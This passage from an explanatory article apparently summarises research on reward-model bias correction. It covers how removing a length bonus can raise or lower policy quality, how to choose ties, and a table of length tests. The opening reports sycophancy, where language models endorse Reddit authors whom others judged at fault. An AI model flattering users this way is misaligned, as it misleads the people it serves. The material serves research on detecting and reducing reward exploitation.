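Sycophancy might also increase when a reward model favours brevity. The researchers analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the author to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the author's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. However, the models also gave separate verdicts on who was at fault, and siding with the author in those verdicts had no reliable link to length. The length penalty in the training experiment didn't significantly increase sycophancy either.

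Removing a truly spurious feature can even lower quality. In the paper's main proof, each response has three features, length, confidence and quality, and the reward model adds them up. A correction then removes length. If $\beta$ stays the same, policy training with the corrected reward changes average quality by

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{quality}),$$

where the covariance is that of the starting model's own responses. If its longer responses tend to be worse, removing the length bonus raises quality. If they tend to be better, the bonus had been helping the policy find good answers, and removing it lowers quality. The reward model, the correction and the test data are identical in both cases, so no score on that test data can tell them apart.

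Some of the loss occurs only because the corrected reward pushes the policy less strongly. In the paper's example, quality improves a third less with the corrected reward. If the developer lowered $\beta$ until both policies drifted equally far from the starting model, the difference would be only about 6%.

### Limiting the damage

A developer can reduce these risks by taking ties only from prompts where the feature doesn't matter. For length, that means leaving out prompts that ask for a summary, a single sentence or a thorough explanation, and for format, leaving out code and requests for tables. This prevents wrong ties, but the reward model may still learn to ignore the feature on the excluded prompts, so the training data should also keep strict pairs in which the feature decides the winner.

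Limiting the share of ties also helps. In the example with a single length weight, the weight falls from 0.02 to 0.013 if ties make up 10% of the data, and to 0.003 if they make up half. A small share of ties provides much of the benefit, as it did in Moya and colleagues' hotel experiment.

The reward model then needs tests on pairs where it should ignore the feature and on pairs where it shouldn't. For length, a basic set might look like this:

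| Pair | Prompt | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Short and long answer with the same content | No mention of length | Nearly equal scores |
| The same two answers | Asks for one sentence | The short answer wins |
| The same two answers | Asks for a detailed guide | The long answer wins |
| Long correct answer and short wrong one | No mention of length | The correct answer wins |
| Two answers that differ only in one wrong number | No mention of length | The correct answer wins |

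A reward model that gave every response the same score would pass the first test and fail the other four. One that simply favoured short answers would pass only the second and perhaps the last.

A fixed set of pairs can't reveal every feature that a reward model will favor when it is used to select responses, so *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends also running best-of-N or a short round of policy training with the corrected reward model. The developer should check how length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness change, using at least two different starting models. None of the 30 published corrections surveyed in the paper came with all the evidence needed to rule out that the reward model had shifted to favoring another feature. A developer who trains on ties could also make the next set of ties from the responses selected during best-of-N or policy training, so that the ties cover the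 unusual features that the reward model overvalues.
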